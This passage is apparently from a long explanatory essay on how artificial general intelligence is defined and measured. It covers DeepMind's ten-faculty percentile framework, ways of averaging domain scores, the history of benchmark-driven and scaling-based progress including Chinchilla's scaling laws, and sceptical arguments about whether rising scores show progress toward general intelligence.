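Burnell and colleagues, whose co-authors include Morris and Legg, published Google DeepMind's framework in March 2026. They objected that earlier proposals, including the Hendrycks definition, did not cover the full breadth of human thought and lacked robust comparisons with people. Their own list has ten faculties. Eight are basic:

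- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The last two abilities on the list are problem solving and social cognition, and each draws on several of the others. Burnell and colleagues leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they would measure it alongside the listed abilities.

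The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators give the system many different tasks for each faculty, including some that people find easy. The tasks should be private, to prevent contamination, and an independent body should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of adults does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. If 1,000 adults take the memory tests and the system does better than 620 of them, it is at the 62nd percentile for memory.

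The result is a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the human median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real tasks. A system that beats the median on all ten would probably do well in many situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would beat the median on all of them. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, only one adult in eleven would do so. A system that just missed the median on one faculty would therefore fail a standard that most people also fail. This makes the median profile a cautious standard for human-level intelligence, and arguably too strict.

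Burnell and colleagues propose testing whole systems, including their built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts work and users never use the model by itself. The drawback is that a system's measured intelligence then depends partly on its harness, the software that gives a model its inputs, memory and tools. For example, AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

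Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, its score reflects its ability to search rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues have no general solution and say evaluators will have to consider each test separately. At a minimum, they would give human participants the same tools.

The framework's published profiles describe three imaginary systems because many of the necessary tests did not exist. To get more tests, Google DeepMind ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, from 17 March to 16 April 2026. Burnell and colleagues offered $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes one entry, an "Optimizer" benchmark for executive functions.

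Evidence about the winners is poor. *AI Model Wins $25,000 Prize in DeepMind Kaggle Competition* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, reports a $25,000 award and complaints about the quality of the entries. It is unreliable because it calls the winner an AI model, although the prizes were for benchmarks. Entrants tested their benchmarks on AI models, but a percentile profile also needs results from a representative sample of people.

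Burnell and colleagues had warned that a system can give wildly different results when it repeats the same task, and Google DeepMind's next benchmark addressed this problem. Humanity's First Exam, which the company launched on 24 November 2026, has 544 prompts and tests whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). The company also offered $50,000 in prizes to people who find tasks that the leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

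### An average or the weakest ability

A system could score 90% across the ten Hendrycks domains, which looks close to AGI, and still be unable to learn a new job. If it had perfect scores in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage, each morning it would have forgotten the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its worst part. Adding up the scores fits badly with that comparison, because a sum lets strength in mathematics make up for having no long-term memory.

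Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a family of averages that gives more influence to low scores. For *n* domain scores *s*, it is:

*M*(*p*) = [ (1/*n*) × Σ *s*^*p* ]^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weak domains matter more. At zero the formula becomes the geometric mean, which for ten domains is the tenth root of the product of the scores. As *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1 instead of choosing one value.

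The table applies these rules to the system with no memory, to one that scores 38% in every domain, and to GPT-5. Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5.

| Rule | Nine domains at 100%, one at 0% | All ten domains at 38% | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90% | 38% | 58% |
| Geometric mean, with Fourati's adjustment | 25% | 38% | 16% |
| Fourati's combined score | 38% | 38% | 24% |
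| Weakest domain | 0% | 38% | 0% |

The first two systems are equally close to AGI by Fourati's combined score. That is hard to accept, because the first needs one breakthrough and the second is mediocre at everything. The score also depends on an arbitrary number. A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one part in a million. Replacing them with one part in a thousand would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16% to 31%, with no change in what the model can do.

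Fourati supports the combined score by noting that it is close to results on difficult reasoning tests. GPT-5 Pro scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's combined score of 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, since it covers only two models and there is no reason 20% on one test should mean the same as 20% on another.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) groups tests into families, such as memory and social interaction, and uses a system's worst result in each family rather than an average. To reach a given level, the system must pass a threshold in every family, so a system with no memory would not qualify as AGI. The thresholds could be lower for less important abilities.

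Such flexibility is necessary because a strict weakest-domain rule gives absurd results for people. Someone born deaf might score close to zero for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. A total inability to form new memories is much more disabling. Choosing between an average and a minimum therefore matters less than deciding which abilities are essential to general intelligence, and neither rule identifies them.

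A percentile profile reports the ten faculties separately, but evaluators still have to combine scores within each one, and the framework doesn't specify how. Burnell and colleagues include both factual knowledge and recall of particular events under memory. A model that scored far above any person on factual knowledge but could not recall any events from the day before could still get a respectable memory score if evaluators averaged the two.

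### Whether human categories fit machines

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes how people differ from one another. Its statistical methods cannot detect an ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree, however much people depend on it. A machine can also have one ability and lack another that usually accompanies it in people. An adult who can do calculus can almost certainly remember a conversation from this morning, but GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Critics conclude that categories based on human differences may be the wrong way to divide up a machine's abilities.

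A test designed for humans may not measure the same ability in a machine. Repeating a spoken list of words backwards is hard for people because they have to remember the list. A language model that receives the list as text can still refer to it while answering, so a perfect score is weak evidence of its ability to hold things in mind. Evaluators would need to check the test's construct validity (how well it measures what it is meant to measure) separately for machines.

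Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They call their taxonomy a starting point because some parts of human cognition will probably not matter for machines, and machines will probably have abilities missing from the list. They also drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, not just differences in test scores, which partly answers the complaint about statistics. Their main defence is that they assess what a system can do, not how it does it. If a system does worse than people on any of the ten faculties, it does not match the generality of human intelligence, even if that faculty corresponds to nothing inside the machine.

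This is a good defence of using the framework as a checklist, but a weaker defence of using the profile to predict how a system will perform at a job, because the links between faculties and real tasks come from research on people. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to establish those links for machines.

The two frameworks also disagree about what counts as having an ability. Suppose an assistant saves notes after each conversation and searches them before the next. Burnell and colleagues regard short-term and long-term memory as mechanisms of the human brain, so they would test only how well the whole system keeps track of information, and good enough notes would count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues regard searching stored documents as a workaround that cannot replace memory that changes with experience. Researchers could help settle this by testing whether the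 assistant gets better at its work over several weeks or only gets better at looking things up.

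## The view that trial, error and more computing power are enough

Many AI researchers expect to reach general intelligence by building systems, testing them and adding computing power, and they think a theory of intelligence can wait. In the same way, someone building an AI assistant can try several memory designs and keep the one that works best. Whether saved notes count as memory matters less to them than to someone drawing up a list of abilities.

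### Programs as experiments

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave an early defence of this approach in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They described each new program as an experiment. A researcher picks a task that seems to need intelligence, writes a program for it, watches it run and uses the failures to design the next program. Many AI programs of the time also worked by trial and error, generating possible solutions and testing them.

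Newell and Simon's main claim was that a machine that stores and manipulates symbols has everything necessary for general intelligence, and that nothing else could be generally intelligent. They called this "an empirical generalization and not a theorem" and compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gave researchers a kind of cause to look for before anyone knew much about germs. Their evidence was twenty years of working programs. The first chess programs counted as successes if they made legal moves with some sign of purpose, and within ten or fifteen years programs were competing with serious amateurs.

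Theory had mostly followed practice. A program from 1955 contained the beginnings of best-first search, which continues from whichever partial solution looks closest to the goal. General discussions of the idea were hard to find until the mid or late 1960s, and by then several researchers had apparently reinvented it. Researchers in automatic theorem-proving put theory first and resisted rules of thumb unless they could prove completeness, a guarantee that the program will find a proof if one exists. Newell and Simon thought this had held theorem-proving back, because its programs kept running out of time while searching through the possibilities until researchers accepted more selective methods.

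Experiments can also mislead, because a method that fails on one generation of computers may succeed on a later one. Newell and Simon reported that chess programs sometimes examined a million or more branches with only modest results, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred. They concluded that brute-force search was an unpromising way to play good chess, which was reasonable given the computers of 1975. Twenty-two years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by brute-force search.

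Their account fits modern AI less well in another respect. They said a researcher could usually find a program's flaw by looking inside it after a few runs. Nobody can reliably do that with a large neural network.

### A shared test in place of a shared theory

In 1969 John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, complained in a letter that speech recognition researchers were not really doing experiments. He said they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite. He thought engineers should stop trying to solve the general problem until the science was ready. The letter persuaded most American companies and universities to limit their work to small problems or leave the field.

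In *Fred Jelinek*, Liberman (2010) credits Jelinek, who led speech recognition research at IBM from 1972, with finding a way round Pierce's objection. Jelinek's group compared methods on fixed training and test data, using a score that a computer could calculate. In 1986 Charles Wayne adopted the idea for a new programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, and made it a competition between research groups.

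This arrangement became known as the common task method. The organisers publish training data, every team attempts the same task, and a referee scores the results on test data that the teams have not seen. The teams do not have to agree about how language works, or even know why their own methods succeed. A system based on grammar and one based on word counts get the same score if they make the same number of errors.

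The frequent tests made it easier for new teams to join and gave DARPA evidence of steady progress that justified further funding, though some researchers complained that they felt back in kindergarten. The tests also allowed small improvements to accumulate. Twenty successive changes that each remove 5% of the remaining errors will together remove 64% of the original errors. A researcher reading a few transcripts would probably miss any one of these changes, but a large enough test can detect it. By 2010, according to Liberman, many small improvements had made speech recognition and machine translation workable in many applications without any major breakthrough. Pierce had expected science to come before engineering, but Liberman thought the engineering might now help the science, since linguists could use the new tools to study vast amounts of speech and text.

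The same method changed computer vision in 2012. An annual contest based on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, gave every team about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each test picture and was marked wrong only if all five were wrong. The winning error rate in 2010 was 28.2%. In 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reported an error rate of 15.3%, while the next best team had 26.2%. Their winning entry, now known as AlexNet, combined seven neural networks, two of which had also learned from a larger set of ImageNet pictures. The other five, trained only on the contest's data, had an error rate of 16.4%, which is the fairer comparison and still almost ten points better than the next best team.

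Most vision researchers had believed that people needed to design a vision system by hand, using a detailed understanding of the task. The 2017 reissue of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how a leading conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues because neural networks gave no insight into how to design such a system. The reviewers may have been right about that, but the ImageNet contest ranked systems by their error rate. Within a year or two of AlexNet's win, the field had switched to neural networks.

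The team had also designed AlexNet largely by trial and error. They ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see what it contributed. Removing any one of the middle layers raised the error rate for a single guess by about two percentage points. In another test, making neighbouring units compete lowered the error rate when the network was allowed five guesses by 1.2 points. During training, the team reduced the size of the adjustments to the network's weights by hand whenever the error stopped falling.

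Krizhevsky and colleagues predicted that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". (GPUs are the graphics chips on which they trained the network.) The winning error rate kept falling. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports 6.7% for 2014, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The 2017 reissue attributes the improvement to more layers and many technical advances as well as better hardware.

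### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general rule from cases like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that general methods that can use more and more computing power eventually beat methods that depend on researchers' knowledge of a task.

- **Chess.** Most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when deep search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997.
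- **Go.** Researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge. About twenty years after the chess result, programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves.
- **Speech.** In a DARPA competition in the 1970s, statistical methods that needed more computation beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Neural networks later took this further.
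- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges or simple shapes that researchers had chosen. Neural networks replaced them and performed much better, with only a few assumptions about images built in.

Sutton's explanation is that computing power gets exponentially cheaper, while researchers usually plan a project as if the amount available will stay the same. Suppose a team spends three years adding expert knowledge to a program, and this improves the program as much as a fourfold increase in computing power would. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every eighteen months, the same budget will buy four times as much after those three years anyway. The extra power can be used for any task, while the expert knowledge helps with only one. The added knowledge may even limit how much the program gains from more computing power, because it often makes the program more complicated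 and harder to scale up.

Sutton writes that search and learning seem to benefit without limit from more computing power. Search tries out many possibilities, and learning improves a system using data or experience. He recommends building in methods that can discover things, rather than what people have already discovered.

Sutton's claim is narrower than people sometimes take it to be. He says that human knowledge always helps in the short term and that researchers could, in principle, combine it with large-scale computation. He does not suggest that computing power is enough by itself, since someone still has to find a method that uses it well. He also gives no date for general intelligence and no proof that search and learning will produce it.

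The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. He observed that Sutton's essay matched a common view among newcomers to AI, who preferred to give learning networks massive computing power rather than design a specialised structure. AlexNet, however, had a specialised structure. Its first layers applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, because its designers assumed that a useful pattern could appear anywhere. Krizhevsky and colleagues called their assumptions about images "strong and mostly correct" and said that these made the network easier to train. Sutton acknowledges that vision networks use such assumptions. The vision case therefore supports building in less knowledge, but it does not show that researchers can do without any.

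The historical evidence is also limited, because Sutton chose four fields where large-scale methods had already won and did not count the projects where more computing power helped little. Deep Blue's engineers had also supplied a good deal of chess knowledge. The lesson is an empirical generalisation, so later experiments could overturn it, as they did Newell and Simon's conclusion about brute-force chess. Still, the four cases are strong evidence that a machine need not copy the way people think they solve a problem.

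### Which method to scale

People often cite the essay as a reason to build larger language models, but Sutton thinks such models are the wrong starting point. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said that they learn to mimic people instead of working out what to do. A language model is trained on what people wrote in given situations, whereas an agent that learns from experience acts, observes what happens and adjusts. Sutton argued that such an agent can tell better actions from worse ones because it has a goal, while a language model has no goal and no standard for the right thing to say. He also objected that language models do not learn from surprises during normal use.

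Sutton agreed that language models use massive amounts of computing power, but added that they also rely on a lot of human knowledge. The internet contains only so much text, while an agent can keep gathering experience. Sutton therefore expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, in which case language models would become another example of the bitter lesson.

Patel suggested using a language model as the starting point for learning from experience. Such a model already gets some answers right, so rewards have something to strengthen. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton accepted that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but considered mathematics a special case because a program can calculate the consequences of its assumptions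 but has to learn how the physical world behaves. Sutton also said that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into it.

The examples in *The Bitter Lesson* weaken Sutton's case here. People labelled the ImageNet photographs, yet Sutton counts vision networks as a success for general methods. So learning from human data cannot be what is wrong with language models. His argument has to be that the data will run out, or that learning from people first will make it harder to learn from experience later. Only experiments can test those predictions. Someone who accepts every example in the essay can still agree with either Sutton or Patel about what to build next.

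### How scaling laws make trial and error predictable

Training a leading language model costs too much for developers to try hundreds of designs at full size, but they can test designs on small models if they know how the results will change with scale. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's training error from its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used.

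Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*a* + *B* / *D*^*b*

*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. *A* and *B* set the size of those two terms, while *a* and *b* determine how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow.

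The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *a* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.28. The team used its results to plan Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives:

*L* = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936

At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14%. An earlier DeepMind model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens of training data. The formula predicts a worse loss of 1.993 for Gopher, although training it took nearly as much computing power. Chinchilla did do better, scoring 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with Gopher's 60%.

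Under the formula, returns also diminish quickly. Halving the second term takes a model nearly eight times as large, and halving the third takes about twelve times as much data, but neither change reduces *E*.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found a mistake in the fit. They recovered most of the data from one of the original graphs and showed that the published constants matched it poorly. The stated margins of error were also far too narrow, since they would have required over 600,000 training runs and the original team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected constants, rounded, are *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, *a* = 0.35 and *b* = 0.37.

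The correction changes Chinchilla's predicted loss only slightly, to about 1.97, but it roughly doubles the optimal model size for the same amount of computation. Training computation is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so a developer with a fixed amount has to choose between a larger model and more data. For the amount used to train Chinchilla, the original constants give an optimal size of between 30 and 40 billion parameters, depending on how one rounds them. The corrected constants give about 70 billion, which is the size the team built.

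Developers also use scaling laws to compare methods. Suppose they test two training methods with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power. The first has losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64, and the second has losses of 3.10, 2.84 and 2.62. A developer who ran only the smallest test would choose the first method. All three results suggest that the second will be clearly better at 1,000 units, because its loss is falling faster. This is a practical form of Sutton's lesson, since the method that does best with little computing power may not do best with much more. But a scaling law is only a pattern in past results, so it may fail at larger scales, and developers cannot use it to find methods that nobody has tried.

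### Why a predicted loss is not a predicted ability

The loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, so the same improvement can reflect different changes in ability. A model's loss might fall by 0.01 because the model has become slightly better at predicting every token, which nobody would notice. It might also fall by 0.01 because the loss on one token in a hundred fell by 1 and the rest stayed the same. If those tokens are the answers to sums, the probability of a correct answer might have risen from 0.3 to 0.8, which is a large improvement in arithmetic. A scaling law for average loss doesn't predict which of these changes will happen.

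A steady improvement can also look sudden on a test. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 11% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, illustrates both the usefulness and the limits of these predictions. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well. Developers can forecast some abilities by measuring them directly in small models, but they need a separate forecast for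 each ability and must first think to test it.

### Progress without an agreed destination

Critics ask how anyone can know that trial and error is approaching general intelligence without first defining it. Newell and Simon had a rough target of behaviour as wide in scope as human action. They did not think a more exact theory had to come first, and they said there is no single "intelligence principle", just as there is no vital principle that explains life. Biologists have learned a lot about living things without agreeing on a definition of life, and AI researchers may be able to do the same with intelligence.

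Those who hold this view also point to continued progress in recent systems. GPT-5 (2025) scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 (2023) on the Hendrycks scale. Hendrycks and colleagues published the scale after OpenAI had released both models, so OpenAI could not have aimed at the total score, although many of the underlying tests already existed. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra came close to full marks on the top tier of FrontierMath. These results are better evidence than Deep Blue's victory, because language models can do many kinds of work. They show that the methods keep producing new abilities, but not that the same methods will close the remaining gaps, such as the one in long-term memory.

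Nguyen, who describes the field's experiments as "alchemical", sees a problem with leaving intelligence undefined. Researchers in each programme tend to judge progress by their own standards, and what counts as intelligence changes as machines succeed at tasks that once seemed hard. Two groups can then both report success without having made progress toward the same goal.

The other common answer is that evolution produced human intelligence through variation and selection, without a theory or definition of intelligence. This is a good reply to anyone who says that theory is indispensable, but it does not show that AI researchers will reach general intelligence in a reasonable time. Evolution took billions of years, and it selected organisms by whether they survived and reproduced in a changing world, which is a much broader test than a benchmark.

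Researchers, unlike evolution, can use intelligence to choose their next experiment, as Turing pointed out, so they may need far fewer attempts. The view would be hard to defend if loss kept falling as the formulas predict but new abilities stopped appearing, or if systems improved only on the kinds of task their developers had trained them on.

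## The view that rising scores do not show progress toward general intelligence

A sceptic can accept every scaling law and benchmark result and still doubt that they show progress toward general intelligence. The field may be progressing toward something else, "general intelligence" may not name a definite goal, or neural networks may lack something that general intelligence requires. These arguments do not depend on one another, but the first two conflict, because the field can only be heading in the wrong direction if the goal is definite.

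### A road that may lead somewhere else

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the usual interpretation of AI's successes the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that AI research follows a single path to true machine intelligence, so even a trivial advance must bring the goal closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Each branch brings the monkey closer to the moon, but it can climb no higher than the treetop.

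Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, finds the fallacy throughout the field's history. Admirers called Deep Blue a first step, IBM said the same of its Watson system, and GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI language model, was called a "step toward general intelligence". Herbert Simon was just as confident in 1960, when he expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists supplied. The programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists had relied on common sense that they never thought to write down. Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle that kept surprising researchers.

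The name of a program or test can suggest an ability that has not been demonstrated. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what still has to be proved. He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and then trying to convince somebody that it understands anything. Mitchell extends the warning to benchmarks such as GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When machines outscored people on tests with names like that, headlines announced that computers read better than people.

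Mitchell also thinks people misjudge which tasks are hard. Perception and movement feel easy because evolution has had so long to perfect them, while chess and algebra feel hard because people do them slowly and consciously. A machine that masters algebra may therefore have made much less progress toward general intelligence than it seems. Mitchell adds that AI researchers usually assume intelligence needs no body, although psychologists and neuroscientists have found close links between abstract thought and the systems that control sensing and movement.

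The best reply is that Dreyfus's argument fits Deep Blue better than it fits language models, which have improved at writing programs, answering medical questions and drafting letters at the same time. Even a mistaken approach can be useful, as the computer scientist Terry Winograd suggested in 1977 when he compared AI to alchemy in a passage that Mitchell quotes. Alchemists never made gold, but their experience supplied data from which others developed chemistry.

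The first-step argument predicts that progress will stall, probably over common sense, and that skill in one area will not carry over to others. It does not predict when progress will stall or how capable systems will be by then.

### A goal that may not be definite

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and four colleagues, argues that no dataset can stand for general ability in vision or language, because every dataset is finite and made in a particular setting for a particular purpose. The paper illustrates this with a 1974 children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots and another for things you find on a wall, and its last door, labelled "Everything Else", opens onto the street.

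Raji and colleagues found that designers had mostly assembled "general" benchmarks from whatever tasks were easy to obtain, rather than from a theory of the ability being tested. They also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's observation that years of competition over standard datasets about irises and mushrooms seemed to have had no effect on botany or mycology. They do not object to contests such as the ones DARPA ran for speech recognition, because those tested one practical task. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) repeats the criticism for current models and adds that the companies promoting claims of human-like reasoning profit from them.

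Raji and colleagues left AGI aside. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues argue that the field should drop it as a goal. They say that sharing a word makes researchers falsely appear to share an aim, that vague aims produce claims nobody can refute, and that money and luck then decide what researchers work on. "General" alone has at least eight meanings in machine learning. It can refer to the number of tasks a system performs, its results on unseen data or the variety of inputs it accepts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to state many specific goals instead, and to let more disciplines and communities help choose them.

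Company definitions of AGI illustrate the problem. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares OpenAI's standard, outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", with Google DeepMind's, being at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks". Neither phrase specifies which humans or which tasks. Leaked documents also described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate $100 billion in profits. A company could reach that figure by selling the same model to more customers.

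Yann LeCun goes further, holding that human intelligence is itself specialised, so even people are not an example of general intelligence. Chollet's range of human tasks already allows for this, so LeCun's point counts against the word "general" more than against the project. A machine with the same specialities as a person would meet most definitions of AGI.

Aguilera Briones explains why the dispute may never end. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", terms from politics, art and morality that competent people keep applying differently because the terms praise as well as describe. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" partly fits this account. The word expresses approval, the concept has several components, and rival groups use it knowing that others disagree. Gallie also requires that the rivals recognise a common model example, and Aguilera Briones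 leaves open whether they do.

In 2023, Microsoft researchers claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, which had handled new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) contrasts this claim with Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence. The two sides of the dispute largely agreed about what GPT-4 had done but disagreed about whether it was evidence of general intelligence.

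Defenders of the goal can reply that bad definitions should be replaced with better ones, such as the Levels of AGI scale. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they cannot rule this out, but they expect any single unifying goal to crowd out other goals. Chollet has also proposed a way to avoid defining intelligence, which is to say that AGI will exist when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that this helps, because researchers now compete for high scores on the ARC puzzles as they do on other benchmarks.

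Their argument is strong against claims that AGI has arrived or is 57% complete. It is weaker against the claim that machines are becoming more general, since recent systems have done so under several of the eight meanings at once. It also implies that people will still disagree about AGI however capable machines become, which only an agreed definition could prove wrong.

### A design that may lack something

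In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity and proposed that it arises because the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts, using rules that apply whichever parts are involved. A neural network could learn the two sentences as unrelated patterns, so its design did not guarantee that it could handle one if it could handle the other. Supporters of neural networks therefore faced a dilemma, because a network without reusable parts and rules could not explain human thought, while a network with them was only another way of building a symbol system.

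The psychologist Gary Marcus turned this into a claim about generalisation. In the late 1990s, he trained small networks to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which all end in 0. The networks failed on odd numbers because the part responsible for the last digit had learned to always output 0. Most people would have guessed that the rule was to copy. In 2019, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar case against relying on scale. As *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) summarises it, statistical pattern recognition cannot recombine familiar parts as robustly as people do. The 2026 paper accepts the scaling laws but objects that higher scores cannot show that a system meets all the requirements of general intelligence if the available benchmarks test only some of them.

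Other critics think different parts are missing. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2025) considers deep neural networks poor candidates for AGI because of their many limitations. In early 2025, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "just scaling up" language models would not produce human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In a report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a chapter on robots and other AI with a physical presence argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge writers assume their readers share, and that a system cannot learn how to act only by reading or watching. But the chapter says there is no intrinsic obstacle to building a machine with a body that performs as well as people.

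Fodor and Pylyshyn showed at most that a network's design does not guarantee systematicity. Training might still produce it, and current language models handle the John and Mary sentences correctly. Experiments on abstraction would have to test whether the models have learned a rule or a very large number of patterns. A model can also write and run a short program that applies the rule exactly. Marcus could count that as a success for symbolic methods, though the model's developers could reply that they never had to build the rule in.

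The architectural argument leads to the most definite prediction of the three. Networks should keep failing on new combinations of familiar parts, and more data should change which combinations they fail on without eliminating the failures.

### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Early in 2026 four professors at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks define it by breadth, meaning ability in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth, meaning strong performance within each. Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence:

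- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries

They say the leading models meet the first two, and that few humans meet the third. They also reject several common requirements, such as being free of error or good at everything, because no person could satisfy them. People have false memories, much as models invent facts. They argue that a body is not essential either, since Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Hawking is an awkward example, because he had learned about the world through an able body before his illness.

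In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replied that the *Nature* article mistakes performance on individual tasks for intelligence and changes the historical meaning of AGI. An abstract of the reply appeared as *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four professors slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", and finds their question more problematic than their answer.

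Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, rejects the comparison between people and language models. Vannacci argues that we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do, whereas we know that a language model works by statistically optimised token prediction. On this view, behaviour could show intelligence only if the known mechanism could not fully account for it. No machine could meet that standard, since its mechanism produces everything it does. The standard would also mean that people would no longer count as intelligent if we could fully explain the brain. And "token prediction" describes what developers train a model to do, not how the trained model reaches a particular answer. Bergen says that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

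The *Nature* article convincingly rejects perfection as a requirement, but it is less convincing when it judges machines as we judge people. An olympiad medal, like skill at chess, is better evidence of general ability in a teenager than in a machine. GPT-5 also scored zero for long-term memory storage on the Hendrycks scale. Johnson reports that the four professors think critics demand too much when they ask for instant learning, but remembering yesterday's conversation is a modest demand.

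### What experts expect

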